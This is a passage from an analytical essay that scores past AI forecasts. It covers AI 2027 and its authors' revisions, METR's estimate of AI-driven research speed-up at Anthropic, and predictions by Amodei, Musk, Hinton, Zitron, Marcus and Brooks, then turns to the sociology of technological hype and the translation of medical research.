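The spread around the averages is wide. In 2026, experts on average gave a 35% chance to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10. So they thought it about 35% likely that AI would matter at least as much as agriculture or the printing press within 14 years, which is remarkable for a group that includes many economists and policy researchers. On questions that have resolved, the same group mostly underestimated AI capabilities, such as performance on programming tests. This is only weak evidence that it also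 underestimates AI's effect on society, because its forecasts were much better on the questions closest to society. The second round also came before the autumn's mathematical results.

### AI 2027 and its authors' revisions

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, is a month-by-month scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superhuman during 2027. The group predicted that the impact of superhuman AI over the next decade would exceed that of the Industrial Revolution. They considered 2027 the single most likely year for superhuman AI to arrive, but their median estimates were somewhat later, which many readers missed. The most likely year comes before the median when some early dates are likely and a long tail of later dates is possible.

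The AI 2027 scenario is unusually easy to check because it contains many numbers. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that actual progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace, so nine months of the scenario take about 14 months. In July 2026 they raised the figure to about 75% based on newer data. The result depends on the averaging method, since averaging the predictions individually instead of by category had already given 75% in February.

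Kurzweil's 86% score for his own predictions is a reason to distrust self-grading, but this group marked itself as too optimistic. Revenue, however, was higher than the scenario predicted. It had the largest AI company earning at a yearly rate of $38 billion in September 2026, and Todd puts Anthropic's actual rate at about $65 billion. The record over the first 18 months is very good for such an extreme scenario, but that period was the easiest to predict, and the most important predictions are for 2027.

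The statistical model behind the dates has had a rougher time. A blogger called titotal attacked it at length in 2025. In the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the group admitted a few mistakes and rejected most of the criticism. It later replaced the model with a new one, and has since published regular revisions:

| When | Forecast |
|---|---|
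| April 2025 | 2027 the most likely year for AGI, medians later |
| Around the start of 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder": late 2029 |
| April 2026 | The same milestone: mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier again; Kokotajlo gives even odds of a "superhuman AI researcher" before 2029 |
| November 2026 | All of the update's authors expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down |

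An automated coder is an AI that programs so well that a leading company would rather lay off its human programmers than stop using AI to program. A superhuman AI researcher is an AI that does research so well that a company would rather rely on it alone than have the world's best human researchers without any AI.

In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved their forecasts earlier, partly because of new measurements. METR's time horizon, the length of task in human working time that AI completes at a given success rate, was doubling faster than they had thought. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four. He also lowered the horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because he found a new model so impressive. With a steady four-month doubling time, that change alone brings the forecast date forward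 by about six months (log₂ 3 × 4). He chose that threshold by judgement, and no measurement could have settled it. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) called this a huge weakness of the method, and added estimates based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers.

### The evidence behind the November revision

The biggest revision followed a report by METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic interviewing researchers and studying internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

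Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI was already making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. That was five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Simple extrapolations of the trend put the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028, and their full model put it in February 2027. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Six months earlier, the panel's median expert had given only a 25% chance of AGI by 2039, even assuming that it comes this century.

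The figure of 1.7 is less certain than it looks. It assumes that AI caused 80% of the acceleration in proportional terms, so a doubling of the pace gives 2^0.8, or about 1.7. METR said it would not be surprised by a total speedup of 1.3 or 3, for which the same calculation gives 1.2 and 2.4. When METR included models from all developers, the total was only 1.4, which gives 1.3. Readers can't easily check these figures, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR states at the top of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

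Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the group's own model had also put the probability of such a speed-up, an acceleration of 1.7 or more by November, at under 4%. Suppose METR would report a figure that high 80% of the time if the speed-up were real, and 15% of the time if it weren't. Starting from 4%, Bayes' rule then gives a probability of only about 18% that it is real. Lifland and colleagues concluded instead that the model was wrong, and looked for the fault. They may well be right, since events had been moving faster than forecasts for years. But they got the February date by keeping only the runs of that same model that matched METR's figures, so those runs may share any fault the model has.

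The economist Karthik Tadepalli had largely endorsed METR's findings before he changed his mind. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026), he argues that METR's report covers only AI research. People who expect a long wait mostly accept that AI may soon automate such research, but they doubt that this would quickly produce AI that beats experts at everything else, where data are harder to collect. The report doesn't address that step. Tadepalli also suspects that more computing power for experiments explains part of the speed-up. His first objection is stronger. It removes much of the support for the 35–65% figure, though it leaves the forecast for a superhuman AI researcher mostly untouched.

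In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026), the blogger referred to earlier as thezvi, records that several well-known commentators shortened their forecasts in the same weeks. They were largely reacting to the same report, so their agreement adds little evidence beyond the report itself.

### Which way a forecast should move

Good forecasters revise their forecasts when new evidence comes in, so frequent revisions don't by themselves show incompetence, though critics often treat them that way. Revisions suggest poor forecasting when an outsider could have predicted their direction.

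Anyone who expects next year's news to shorten their AGI timeline should shorten it now. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance of AGI by 2030 and is waiting for a report. She thinks there is a 40% chance that the report will be impressive, in which case she will raise her forecast to 45%. Otherwise she will lower it to 20%. The average of her future forecasts is 0.4 × 45% + 0.6 × 20% = 30%, which is her current forecast. If she instead expected to stay at 30% after an unimpressive report, the average would be 36%, and she should forecast 36% today.

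In 2021, the economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin turned a related idea into a test. It compares how much a person's probability moves, measured by the sum of the squared changes, with how much their uncertainty falls. Uncertainty at probability p is p × (1 − p). For a rational forecaster, the movement and the fall in uncertainty are equal on average. In the example, the expected movement is 0.4 × 0.15² + 0.6 × 0.10² = 0.015. Uncertainty starts at 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 and falls on average to 0.195, also a drop of 0.015.

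A forecaster who goes from 30% to 50% and back, twice, has a total movement of 0.16 but is as uncertain as at the start. Forecasters who do this regularly are overreacting to news, while those who become very sure without having moved much are underreacting. Like calibration, the test needs many forecasts.

The test doesn't directly apply to the dates in the table of revisions, because they refer to different milestones. But the dates did move in both directions, which is a better sign than moving steadily in one. Kokotajlo had forecast AGI for 2027, changed this to 2028 before the scenario came out, and then moved his dates later still before starting to move them earlier. The last three revisions were all towards earlier dates.

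The benchmark forecasts look worse. They were too low on MATH and MMLU in both 2021 and 2022, and on programming in 2025. In spring 2026, the panel's year-end forecast for the longest task was nearly met within weeks. The forecasters were different and the questions differed slightly, but the errors share a cause, so they don't count as four separate failures. Still, anyone who had read the earlier results could have improved the later forecasts by raising them. Todd says he did this at the end of 2025, and that his forecasts became more accurate afterwards.

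The AI Impacts surveys sampled mostly new people each time, so the changes between surveys don't show one group revising its forecasts. Still, it is odd that the forecast date for machines doing every task moved only one year earlier over six years of rapid progress, then 13 years earlier in the next year. The researchers seem to have reacted too little for years, then all at once after ChatGPT made the progress obvious.

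Even a perfectly rational forecaster can predictably revise in one direction most of the time, if rare large revisions the other way balance the small ones. Someone who gives even odds that AI will outperform experts at nearly everything by the end of 2027 should lower that probability a little in every month of 2027 that passes without strong signs of it. The original forecast implied this series of small reductions, so critics would be wrong to call it backtracking. The forecast would have failed only if such AI didn't arrive by the deadline far more often than the stated odds allow, and a single year can't show that.

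## What company leaders, commentators and sceptics said, and what happened

AI company leaders were the main exception to the pattern Todd found, since they mostly expected progress sooner than it came. The public hears from them and from the best-known sceptics far more often than from forecasting panels. Their statements are harder to score than a panel's answers because few include a probability or a way to measure the result, and because they mix claims about capability, use and social effect.

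### Ninety per cent of the code

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and might be writing "essentially all of the code" in twelve months (CFR, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*). The 90% prediction was about use and had a deadline of September 2025, but he didn't say whose code he meant or how to count it.

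His prediction was wrong by a wide margin for the software industry as a whole. After the deadline, The Information asked Claude, Anthropic's model, to grade it, and Claude gave it an F. Claude estimated from industry surveys that AI generated about 40% of all code, and only 20–25% of the code that went into production.

Amodei's prediction was more accurate if he meant only Anthropic. In October 2025 he told Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, that it was "absolutely true" there, then added that it held on many teams but "not uniformly". Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated that AI wrote about 50% of Anthropic's merged code, which is code that programmers have added to a shared codebase. The share was closer to 90% if it included all useful code, such as scripts that people run once and throw away.

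In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, said AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic itself gave a lower figure of over 80% in June (Ghosh, 2026, *80% Code Used In Claude Is Written By Claude, Claims Anthopic*). Its filing for a stock-market listing gave over 90% for September (金融界, 2026, *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写*).

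Other companies were well behind. DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* (2026) reports what developers at more than 400 companies said about their own work. DX treats their answers as the share of coding work they hand to AI, not as a count of lines of code.

| Date | Whose code | Share written by AI | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Anthropic | About 50% | Outside estimate of merged code |
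| January 2026 | Anthropic | "Pretty much 100%" | An employee's post |
| First quarter of 2026 | DX's survey | 27.4% | Developers' own reports |
| Second quarter of 2026 | DX's survey | 51.9% | Developers' own reports |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | Over 80% | Company announcement |
| September 2026 | Anthropic | Over 90% | Company filing |

Amodei's prediction probably came true at Anthropic 15 to 18 months after he made it, rather than in the three to six months he had forecast. Across the industry, it still hadn't come true after 15 months.

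Seven months after Amodei made the prediction, Redwood Research interpreted him as giving it about a 65% chance of coming true within six months, which left 35% for a longer wait. If a sceptic had given 75% to a longer wait, the result would favour the sceptic by a likelihood ratio of only about 2, which is weak evidence about whose judgement is better. Redwood Research was more worried that Amodei had called the prediction true when it wasn't.

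Even if the 90% figure is correct, it means less than it seems to. In his interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Dwarkesh Patel pointed out to Amodei that compilers, which turn a programmer's text into machine instructions, in one sense already write all the lines of code. Amodei agreed, called his own measure "a very weak criterion", and complained that people had taken him to mean that companies would need 90% fewer engineers.

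The code that AI adds is often worth less than the code people wrote before. METR (2026) suggests that AI may speed people up more than twentyfold on code that nobody would otherwise have written, and that such code may be worth 5–20% as much as normal code. Suppose a programmer writes 100 useful lines and AI adds 900 lines worth 5% as much. AI has then written 90% of the code, but the value of the output has risen by only 45%. Anthropic's engineers contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Yet the company's estimate, published with one of its models earlier in 2026, was that AI had sped up its research and development by "well short of" a factor of two. The lower value of the added code helps to explain the difference.

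Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) was the most favourable assessment from outside the company. Its author had saved Amodei's prediction for a year, expecting to laugh at it, but decided that Amodei was wrong only in oversimplifying. People were using AI to build programs that would otherwise never have existed, so AI was adding code as well as replacing what programmers would have typed.

### Hinton and the radiologists

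In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than them within five years. He added that it might take ten years, which most retellings leave out, but those ten years have now passed too.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks the prediction as missed. The number of American radiologists rose 17.3%, from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023. The research institute that counted them expects the number to grow another 25.7% by 2055, but still expects a shortage.

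The ledger scored Hinton's prediction on its social effect, but the prediction was mainly about capability, and his record on capability is better. In 2020 a Google system beat all six radiologists in one test of spotting breast cancer on mammograms. But radiologists also examine patients, perform procedures, advise other doctors and take responsibility for the diagnosis. A machine can do better at one part of a job without reducing the number of people who do the whole job, and if it makes scans cheaper, doctors may order more.

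Hinton told *The New York Times* in 2025 that he had been talking only about reading images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Bolt (2026) reports in *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* that Hinton has since admitted his job predictions were wrong. His advice would have done real harm if medical schools had followed it. An American radiologist needs about nine years of training after college, so students who gave up on radiology in 2016 would have been missing from hospitals in 2025.

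### Musk and Altman

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and the AI company xAI, has the longest record of missed dates. In October 2016 he said a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. No Tesla made a similar trip until the end of 2025, when an owner reported crossing the country without touching the controls, though he sat ready to take over. In April 2019 Musk said that "next year for sure" there would be over a million Tesla robotaxis on the road. There were none in 2020. Tesla opened its first paid robotaxi service, a small one in Austin, in June 2025, with an employee in each car.

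Self-driving taxis were possible by then. Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a driverless service to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020. But one service in a few suburbs was far short of the enormous scale Musk had predicted.

Musk has made similar predictions about AI. In 2024 he wrote that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year". The forecaster and blogger jessicata, who collects predictions on the forum LessWrong every year, judged this mostly false, though AI's uneven abilities made it hard to score. In 2025 Musk said that AI smarter than any human at anything might arrive that year, and otherwise "next year for sure", a phrase he had also used about robotaxis. That deadline is the end of this month, and he will almost certainly miss it too, since AI still fell short of an ordinary office employee in Hong's test.

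In January 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that the first AI agents, systems that carry out a series of steps by themselves, might "join the workforce" that year and materially change the output of companies. AI Forecast Ledger marks this prediction as missed, which seems too harsh for software companies. Fortune reports that Cherny submitted 22 sets of code changes in one day and 27 the day before, all written by Claude. The verdict is fairer for other companies, since AI helped with only 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025. Strictly speaking, no outcome could have proved Altman wrong, because he wrote only that agents "may" do this.

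| Who and when | Claim | Kind | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, 2016 | Deep learning beats radiologists, so stop training them | Capability and social effect | 2021, perhaps 2026 | Better at some image reading; the profession grew |
| Musk, 2016 | A Tesla drives itself across America | Capability | End of 2017 | About eight years late, with a person supervising |
| Musk, 2019 | Over a million robotaxis | Use | End of 2020 | Missed; first small service four and a half years later |
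| Musk, 2024 | AI smarter than any single human | Capability | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Altman, January 2025 | Agents join the workforce and change companies' output | Use and social effect | End of 2025 | Partly true in software |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code | Use | September 2025 | About a year late at Anthropic; about half elsewhere by mid-2026 |

Amodei has also made larger predictions whose deadlines haven't passed. At the same event in March 2025, he said he was 70–80% confident that models as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners in many fields would arrive within two, three or perhaps four years. That month his company gave the US government an earlier estimate of late 2026 or early 2027, without a probability. He also expects AI to displace half of entry-level knowledge workers within five years. In an article on his essay about the risks of AI, Fortune (2026) observes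 that he has been more accurate about when capabilities arrive than about their effects.

### Testing Todd's rule

Todd suggests that anyone who had assumed company leaders' six-month promises would take six to 18 months would have done pretty well. By that rule, the actual wait is one to three times the promised wait. We can test this on the claims above by dividing the actual wait by the promised one.

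| Claim | Promised wait | Actual wait | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei: 90% of the code at Anthropic | 6 months | 15–18 months | 2.5–3 |
| Amodei: 90% of the code in the industry | 6 months | More than 15 months | Over 2.5 |
| Musk: coast-to-coast drive | 14 months | 110 months | 7.9 |
| Musk: robotaxis, counting the first small service | 20 months | 74 months | 3.7 |

Amodei's claim barely fits Todd's rule, and only on the reading most favourable to Amodei. Todd may well have had this famous example in mind when he made the rule, in which case it isn't an independent test. Musk's promises about self-driving cars clearly don't fit the rule. But Todd was describing the last 18 months of AI progress, and cars have to work safely on public roads, where testing is slow and a mistake can kill somebody.

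The rule works better for mathematics. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, said in mid-2025 that there would probably be world-class AI mathematicians within a year. OpenAI's Navier-Stokes proof came about 14 months later. Another optimist on jessicata's list gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025, a prediction that was about nine months too early. For comparison, Lifland and Kokotajlo found that events were moving at about 75% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, so they take about 1.3 times as long.

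Nobody can calculate a ratio for an unfulfilled promise, and some promises will never be fulfilled. In 2025 one commentator predicted that an AI agent called Manus would replace half of all white-collar jobs in another six months. A rule based on the promises that came true would overstate the accuracy of predictions like this.

With that caution, the rule gives a wide but useful range for Anthropic's largest claim. March 2025 to January 2027 is 22 months, and multiplying that by one to three puts the arrival of systems that match Nobel Prize winners between January 2027 and September 2030.

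### Zitron's predictions of decline

Ed Zitron, a writer and podcaster who also runs a public relations firm, was the most widely cited AI sceptic Luu had come across. In 2026 Luu scored the predictions by Zitron whose deadlines had passed and found nearly all of them wrong.

In November 2024, Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and argued that the big technology companies were forcing AI on people because they no longer knew how to grow. Meta's revenue rose by 22% in 2025 and by 30% in the first half of 2026, and revenue at Google's parent company rose by 15% and 23% over the same periods. Zitron also said that Google's target of 500 million Gemini users by the end of 2025 was so unrealistic that Google's chief executive should lose his job. Gemini reached 750 million users. He saw no realistic buyer for the programming company Cursor, which later sold for $60 billion.

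Zitron's claims about capability were no better. In 2024 he said he saw "no signs" that the design behind language models could do significantly more than it already did, according to a collection of his statements by the Hacker News commenter simianwords. Later that year, models came out that used the same basic design but reasoned at length before answering, and they greatly improved results in mathematics and programming. In January 2026 he still described models as basically the same as a year earlier.

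Luu asked ChatGPT for a list of predictions that favoured neither right nor wrong ones, and then read the posts himself. He left out claims that nothing could disprove and claims that were almost bound to be true, such as the prediction that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money. A critic on Reddit had shortened that to a prediction of collapse and counted it as a failure, although OpenAI did raise a lot more money.

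Leaving out such claims is right, because easy predictions can make a terrible record look good. Suppose a commentator is 99% sure of each of nine bold predictions and gets them all wrong. Their Brier score is 0.98, almost the worst possible. If they add 91 predictions of near-certain events, also at 99% and all correct, their average improves to 0.09, which looks excellent, though they have shown no extra skill.

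Luu, one of the openly scornful judges, says his post almost certainly contains errors. Zitron's central claim, that the AI business will collapse financially, also remains open. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street* (2026) reports that Anthropic expected its first quarterly operating profit, of $559 million, in the second quarter of 2026. But LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) notes that the company has committed to enormous payments for computing power and depends on large customers whose spending could change. A financial collapse would not make Zitron right about what the models can do, just as the crash of internet shares in 2000 did not make Stoll right about online shopping.

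### Marcus and Brooks

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, has a more mixed record. He predicted that by the end of 2025 no single AI system would solve more than four of ten tasks he had chosen with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher. The tasks ranged from following the plot of an unfamiliar film to writing prize-winning books. Jessicata marked the prediction as correct. A reader objected that one recent model could probably do the programming task too, but that would have made only two successes, still within Marcus's limit of four. His bet with Brundage, that AI won't manage eight of the ten, runs until the end of 2027.

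In March 2024 Marcus predicted that the year would bring no massive advance, and either no GPT-5 or a disappointing one. He was right about GPT-5, which didn't come out until August 2025, but much less right about the advance, because the first reasoning models arrived in September 2024. His clearest miss was in mathematics, where he called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy", and about a year later AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem and hundreds of less famous problems.

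Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who once led the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has the most orderly record of the three. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel on his website. For most of them he gave a "no earlier than" year. He reviews the predictions every New Year's Day and plans to continue until 2050.

Some of his predictions were very close. He expected the first driverless taxi service in a major American city, with limits on places and hours, no earlier than 2022. Cruise began charging for night-time driverless rides in San Francisco in June 2022. He expected conversational agents that keep track of a long context and don't fall into obvious patterns to appear in the laboratory no earlier than 2023. ChatGPT came out a month before 2023 began.

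Brooks was too cautious about the next step for taxis. He predicted that a driverless service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points, even within a limited area, would come no earlier than 2032. Waymo opened a very similar service to everyone in San Francisco in 2024. Brooks replies that remote staff still help cars that get stuck, and that "self-driving" no longer means what it meant in 2018. He has a point about the meaning, but a passenger would probably say that the service exists.

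A "no earlier than" prediction fails only if the thing arrives sooner. Someone who said "no earlier than 2050" about a hundred inventions would have a nearly perfect record for years, and would be wrong only when something important happened. Brooks took a risk by choosing many near dates, so his score is worth more than most sceptics'. It is still a better test of whether he resists hype than of whether he would notice an epochal change.

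### How the choice of claims fixes the score

Lists of predictions about AI reach very different conclusions, even when they cover much the same years.

| Collection | How somebody chose the claims | Fully right | Usual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forecast Ledger | The "loudest" public predictions | 1 of 5 | Expected too much |
| jessicata | Notable statements about 2025 | 1 of 11 | Expected too much |
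| State of AI Report | Its authors' own yearly predictions | 33 of 69 | Wrong date |
| Todd | Answers to a panel's set questions, and public forecasts | Not counted | Expected too little |

Of the nine predictions that jessicata marked as false, eight overestimated AI and one, her own, underestimated it. Todd found the opposite for the forecasting panel. Both are probably right about the people they looked at. As jessicata notes, people who make striking short-term predictions in public tend to expect AI to be impressive. Panel members, by contrast, have to answer every question, even when they have nothing exciting to say.

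Another problem with the ledger is that it turns probabilities into yes or no, which can produce a "hit" for someone who thought the event unlikely. Its one success is listed as Yudkowsky correctly predicting that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. In fact he had given this a probability of at least 16%, in a disagreement with the researcher Paul Christiano, who gave 8%. Yudkowsky's forecast was better than Christiano's, but he hadn't predicted that an AI would win.

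The State of AI Report, a yearly review by the investor Nathan Benaich and colleagues, avoids some of these faults. It ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, and the following year's edition grades them. From 2018 to 2025 it had 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, so 48% of the predictions were fully right, or 57% if partial hits count as half. The 2025 predictions did worst on full hits, with two out of ten, though another five were partial hits.

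On the forecasts up to 2024, the authors scored 75% for industry, which includes products and adoption, and 63% for research, but only 38% for investment and for geopolitics. Investment and geopolitics had only four predictions each, so one more hit would have raised either score by 25 percentage points. The authors' most common mistake was timing. In 2023, for example, they predicted that within a year somebody would spend over $1 billion on training a single model. They marked this as a miss, but it happened later. The authors grade themselves and give no probabilities, so readers can't tell how well calibrated they are.

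Such lists of claims include few moderate predictions, because few people become famous for saying that AI will keep improving quickly while most offices look much the same next year. That prediction has been close to the truth. However fairly the claims are scored, the lists also leave out events that hardly anyone predicted, such as the autumn's proofs.

### AI as a normal technology

The most developed case for expecting slow effects is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published in April 2025 by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They argue that AI will transform the economy and society slowly, "on the timescale of decades". They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. They could accept that AI will reach level 8 on Silver's scale but reject the claim that it will do so in a few years.

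They separate several steps. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people start to use the products, and organisations change how they work. Each step moves at its own speed, and faster invention does little to speed up change in organisations. Benchmarks make the gap between invention and practical use look smaller than it is, because the parts of a job that are easy to test are often the parts that AI does best. A model that passes the bar exam, for example, has not been tested on most of a lawyer's daily work.

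The last step is slowest where mistakes can cause serious harm. A hospital can't safely test an unreliable system on patients, and rules often forbid it. Narayanan and Kapoor also stress that many people use AI only lightly. A survey found that 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but they point out that this use amounted to only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. They cite the dynamo's long delay in factories as one of their main precedents.

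The strongest reply is that AI differs from a dynamo in ways that should shorten the delay. Patel told Amodei that "diffusion is cope", meaning that people blame slow adoption when the models aren't good enough. Firms hire new people all the time, although each one needs months to learn the job. An AI system can read a company's files in minutes, and a firm can copy one that has worked well. Patel argued that if AI could do the work, firms would find it easier to take on than a person.

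Amodei expects AI to spread much faster than any earlier technology, but not instantly. He says that although a developer can start using his company's programming tool at once, start-ups adopt it many months before a large food business does, because lawyers and security staff there have to approve it first. This is good evidence for some delay, though Amodei has a commercial interest in the tool.

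In July 2025, Alexander and others at the AI Futures Project raised a different objection, that AI companies can use AI in their own research without waiting for hospitals, regulators or cautious customers. They argued that if this sped up research enough, the resulting systems could be so capable that the old delays would no longer apply. This is the main point in dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor think that useful knowledge comes largely from trying systems in the world, so faster laboratory research would soon meet the same delays.

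The two sides agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement with several of the people behind AI 2027. It said that AI would be at least as big a deal as the internet, that most existing benchmarks would probably soon be too easy, and that AI might still regularly fail at mundane tasks. They also agreed that AI is a normal technology for now, but that a system able to do everything people do would not be one. Narayanan and Kapoor had therefore not ruled out an epochal change, but they thought it was a long way off.

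### What the 2026 figures can settle

Adoption has been faster than most forecasters expected but, as Carollo and colleagues found for American firms, it is still shallow.

Of all the evidence, revenue fits worst with the idea that AI is a normal technology. Amodei says that Anthropic's revenue grew about tenfold in each of the three years to 2025. The Next Web reports revenue of $4.8 billion for the first quarter of 2026 and an expected $10.9 billion for the second, which is more than in the whole of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning $100 billion a year by July, but that is less than 0.1% of the world's yearly output. Tenfold growth also can't last, because it would take Anthropic's revenue from about $10 billion at the end of 2025 to $10 trillion at the end of 2028, roughly a third of the American economy.

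AI has had no large effect on employment or output so far, which fits the slow view. Lenz quotes an estimate by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis that AI-related categories added 0.97 percentage points to American growth in the first three quarters of 2025. This doesn't contradict the slow view, because most of that growth was spending on things like computers, software and data centres. The estimate shows how much money people are putting into AI, not how much more they produce by using it.

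The delay is easiest to see in programming, where people use AI most. According to Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*, the AI-assisted share of code in the United States rose from about 5% in 2022 to nearly 30% at the end of 2024, while programmers' productivity rose by only 3.6%. Today's tools are far better, but new bottlenecks have appeared. DX found that the median set of code changes grew from 44 lines to 72 between July 2025 and June 2026, and people still have to check much of that code.

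None of this strongly favours either side yet, because Todd and most of the forecasting panel, including many who think AGI may come within a decade, also expected small effects on jobs and output by 2026. The speed-up that METR reported at Anthropic is more relevant to the dispute, because the two sides expected different early results only in that kind of work.

Adoption should become a better test fairly soon. The panel's experts expected AI to assist with 18% of working hours by 2030. If the share grew steadily from 5.7% at the end of 2025 to 18% five years later, it would grow by about 26% a year and reach 9% at the end of 2027. If it doubled every year instead, it would reach about 23% by then and over 90% two years later. An ordinary survey could distinguish 9% from 23%, though programmers' experience suggests that output would take longer to rise.

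## How bold announcements are made and what they are worth as evidence

Nobody can score a prediction until its deadline passes, so someone who hears today that AI is about to change everything has to decide how far to believe it before the outcome is known. That person often knows little more than who made the claim and what the claimant stands to gain. Sociologists and medical researchers have studied how such announcements come about and how often they come true, mostly for technologies other than AI.

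### How promises attract money and allies

A company with no product has no sales to show investors, so it has to describe the sales it could have in the future. In the early 1990s the Dutch sociologist Harro van Lente studied such promises and argued that they draw attention, guide people's work and make spending look legitimate. *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) introduced the field that grew out of such work. In *A Sociology of Expectations*, Brown and Michael (2003) describe the field's approach as looking at the future instead of into it. They ask who is using a forecast and for what, without judging whether it is right.

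A promise can help to fulfil itself. Suppose a researcher announces that a new kind of battery will halve the price of electric cars. A funder pays for a laboratory, students choose the subject, and rival firms start their own projects for fear of missing out. Once enough firms are counting on the battery, the promise becomes a target for their engineers. The usual example is Moore's law, Gordon Moore's 1965 forecast that the number of components on a computer chip would keep doubling. Chip makers and their suppliers planned around that schedule for decades, which helped keep it true.

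Enthusiasm doesn't guarantee that a technology will work. Brown and Michael studied the hope of transplanting animal organs into people. A patient's body might reject the organ because the animal was too different from a human, or an animal disease might infect the patient because the two were too similar. Money could pay for research on both problems, but it couldn't guarantee a solution. Researchers most need visionary claims at the start, when they have the least evidence for them. According to the Expectations Network's *About the network*, new fields often rely heavily on such claims, and the early hype often far exceeds the results.

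Confidence also varies with a person's distance from the work. In a 1990 book on missile guidance, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie described a "certainty trough". The engineers who had built a guidance system knew its weaknesses, while people who were committed to it but hadn't built it had the fewest doubts.

### The hype cycle

Gartner, a firm that sells technology research to businesses, has drawn the rise and fall of expectations as a curve since 1995. After a breakthrough, expectations rise quickly to a "peak of inflated expectations" and then fall into a "trough of disillusionment". They recover as early users learn what the technology is good for, and level off when it becomes mainstream. Gartner says the full cycle takes three to five years in many cases, and acknowledges that some innovations "fall off along the way".

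Researchers who tested the curve found problems with it. Steinert and Leifer (2010), in *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, followed 46 energy technologies through Gartner's charts from 2003 to 2009. For three of them, including tidal power and solar panels, they compared the charts with counts of news articles and internet searches. They strongly criticised Gartner's method and wanted it to rest on a mathematical model. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked for the cycle in Gartner's own databases and found inconsistencies there too. The investor Michael Mullany reviewed every Gartner chart of emerging technologies from 2000 to 2016. He concluded, in a passage quoted in *Hype cycles, heroic journeys and the wizards of innovation*, that the median technology doesn't follow the curve and that people believe in the curve because their memories are biased.

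The Economist extended Mullany's work in August 2024. *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* estimated that perhaps a fifth of technologies go through the whole cycle, and that six in ten of those that fall into the trough never come back. If coming back means widespread use, the two figures imply that only about half of all technologies fall into the trough (0.2 ÷ 0.4). Cloud computing, for example, became standard without a crash. The excitement about a 3D printer in every home died and hasn't returned.

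Enthusiasts like the hype cycle because it lets them treat bad news as a stage on the way to success. By The Economist's figures, a technology in the trough has about a 40% chance of recovering, which isn't small but hardly makes disappointment a good sign. In the same article, The Economist noted that only 5.1% of American companies were using AI to produce goods and services, and suggested that "easy come, easy go" was a better guide to AI's future than the hype cycle. Less than two years later, OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning $100 billion a year.

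### Promises and press releases in medicine

Medicine offers better data, because trials and licences leave a public record. For *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications* (2003), Despina Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues collected 101 articles from 1979 to 1983 in six leading basic science journals. Each clearly promised a new way to treat or prevent disease. The researchers then checked what had become of each promise about twenty years later. *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings* gives the results:

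| Stage reached | Findings, out of 101 |
|---|---|
| A published randomised trial | 27 |
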